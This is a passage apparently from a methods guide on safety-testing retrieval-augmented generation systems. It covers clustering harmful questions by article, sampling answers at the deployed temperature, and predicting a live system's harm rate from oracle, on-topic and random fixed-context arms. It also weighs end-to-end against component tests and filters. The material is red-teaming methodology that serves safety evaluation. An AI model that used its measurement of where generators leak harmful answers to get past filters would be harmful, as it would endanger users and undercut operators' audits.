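where m is the average number of questions per article and ICC measures how similar the differences between arms are within an article. With three questions per article and an ICC of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.4 and the 469 questions become about 660. The effect can be far larger with big groups. In one of Kotawala's comparisons, the requirement rose from 432 questions to 13,621 after grouping by school subject, with about 860 questions in each group.

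Results for questions that share an article may be correlated, so the simplest solution is to write only one harmful question per article. If an article has several, the experimenter should cluster standard errors by article or compute the confidence interval by repeatedly resampling whole articles. Reusing the same few random documents across questions creates a similar dependence, so each question should have its own random documents.

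### Asking each question more than once

Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran their models at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next token, so repeating their test would produce nearly the same answers. Deployed systems often run at a higher temperature, where a model may refuse a question on one attempt and give a harmful answer on the next. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the behavior under study and can increase the variation between questions.

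It is better to sample several answers to each question at the deployed temperature. In one of Miller's examples, two answers per question reduce the variance of the average score by a third and four reduce it by half. No number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

The experimenter should average the four answers to each question into one score in each arm, because answers to the same question are not independent, and then analyze the differences between arms. McNemar's test does not apply to these averages, but a confidence interval for the mean difference works well.

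The share of questions with at least one harmful answer is also worth reporting, since a determined user can ask again. If every attempt at a question has a 5% chance of producing a harmful answer, four independent attempts would produce at least one for about 19% of questions.

### Returning to the deployed system

The auditors can now use the fixed-context arms to predict the live system's harm rate. They sort the documents the live retriever returned for each question into those that contain the answer, those that are only on the subject, and those that are unrelated. They then apply the mixture formula from the first section, weighting each arm's harm rate by how often its kind of context occurred.

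This design can improve on the formula. The first section warned that a retriever may find more answers for the very questions that a generator tends to answer. Here every question has also gone through every arm, so the experimenter can use the rate for the particular questions that fell into each group. These figures are invented:

| Live context | Questions | Matching arm | Harm rate, all 500 questions | Harm rate, only the questions in this row |
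|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the answer | 150 | Oracle | 40% | 50% |
| On-topic without the answer | 250 | On-topic | 8% | 6% |
| Unrelated | 100 | Random | 2% | 2% |

The overall rates predict that 16.4% of live answers will be harmful. The rates for the questions in each row predict 18.4%. The second forecast is better because the retriever happened to find the answers to questions that the model is more willing to answer.

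The rates and the live result must come from runs with the same instruction, and the rates must come from the fixed-context arms. Rates from the live run would always reproduce its total, as Llama-3-8B's rates for safe and unsafe documents did earlier, so they cannot test a prediction.

Suppose that the live system in the invented example gives harmful answers to 24% of questions. The prediction is 5.6 points too low, which could have several causes:

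- The live contexts may be more useful than their labels suggest, perhaps because several documents each supply part of an answer.
- The auditors may have missed answers in the live documents.
- The live process may affect the generator in some other way, as the timing of the fetch did for most models in the study by Nawal and colleagues.

The experimenter can narrow this down by saving every live context and replaying it to the same generator as a fixed context, with the same instruction. If the harm rate is again about 24%, the cause is in the documents or their labels. If it falls to about 18%, the cause is something that happens during the live run, such as the tool call or the agent's earlier messages.

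If the live rate is below the prediction, a filter may have blocked some answers, or the live retriever may have placed the oracle document where the model tends to overlook it. The experimenter should also compare the predicted and observed rates within each group, since errors in different groups may cancel out and produce a close overall match by luck.

### The case for testing the whole system

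The best argument for end-to-end tests is that the parts of a RAG system interact, so results for separate parts may not add up. Levy and colleagues measured three changes that each improved retrieval on its own. Together they should have raised a standard score for ranking the top ten results by 46.6%, but the combined system improved by only 17.2%. In 17 such combinations, the actual gain fell short of the prediction by 7% to 72%, with a median of 41%.

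The best system also depended on the size of the collection. With 200,000 documents, the design that led on a small collection scored 13.7% lower than the best one, and the ranking had already changed at 25,000. A safety test on a small sample of a company's documents could likewise favor the wrong retriever. But Levy and colleagues measured retrieval and accuracy on harmless questions, so the size of these effects on safety is unknown. They also found that improvements to separate parts had roughly additive effects on how faithfully answers followed the documents, so parts do not always interact strongly.

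Fixed contexts have a more direct problem when generators rewrite the search queries. One generator may search for safety advice and another for instructions, and giving both the same documents removes this real difference from the test.

Filters are also hard to test separately. Indira Saravanan and Fraser point out that a deployed system may filter its collection, the user's question, the retrieved documents and the final answer. If two filters each block 60% of harmful answers on their own, together they could block between 60% and 100%, depending on how many harmful answers both miss. Measuring their combined effect requires a test with both switched on.

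These arguments favor end-to-end tests for judging a finished system, but they don't help to find the cause of a result. The choice of test should follow the decision:

| Decision | Test that should decide |
|---|---|
| Whether to release a particular system now | End-to-end, with the full collection and every filter |
| Which generator to use when the retriever or collection will change | The Oracle arm, with harmless questions to check reading |
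| Which retriever to use with a given generator | End-to-end, changing only the retriever |
| Whether removing documents that contain the answer would be enough | The On-topic arm, with the instruction used in the deployed system |
| Why the harm rate rose after an update | The fixed-context arms and a replay |

*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) varies only the retrieval strategy and keeps the generator, prompt, questions and document chunks the same. A safety test could use the same design but would need both harmful and harmless questions.

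A system may pass the end-to-end test even though its generator answers most harmful questions in the Oracle arm. Releasing that system may be reasonable if its collection is closed and well audited, but its safety depends on the collection containing no harmful answers or the retriever failing to find them. An operator who releases it should repeat the end-to-end test whenever someone adds documents or changes the retriever.
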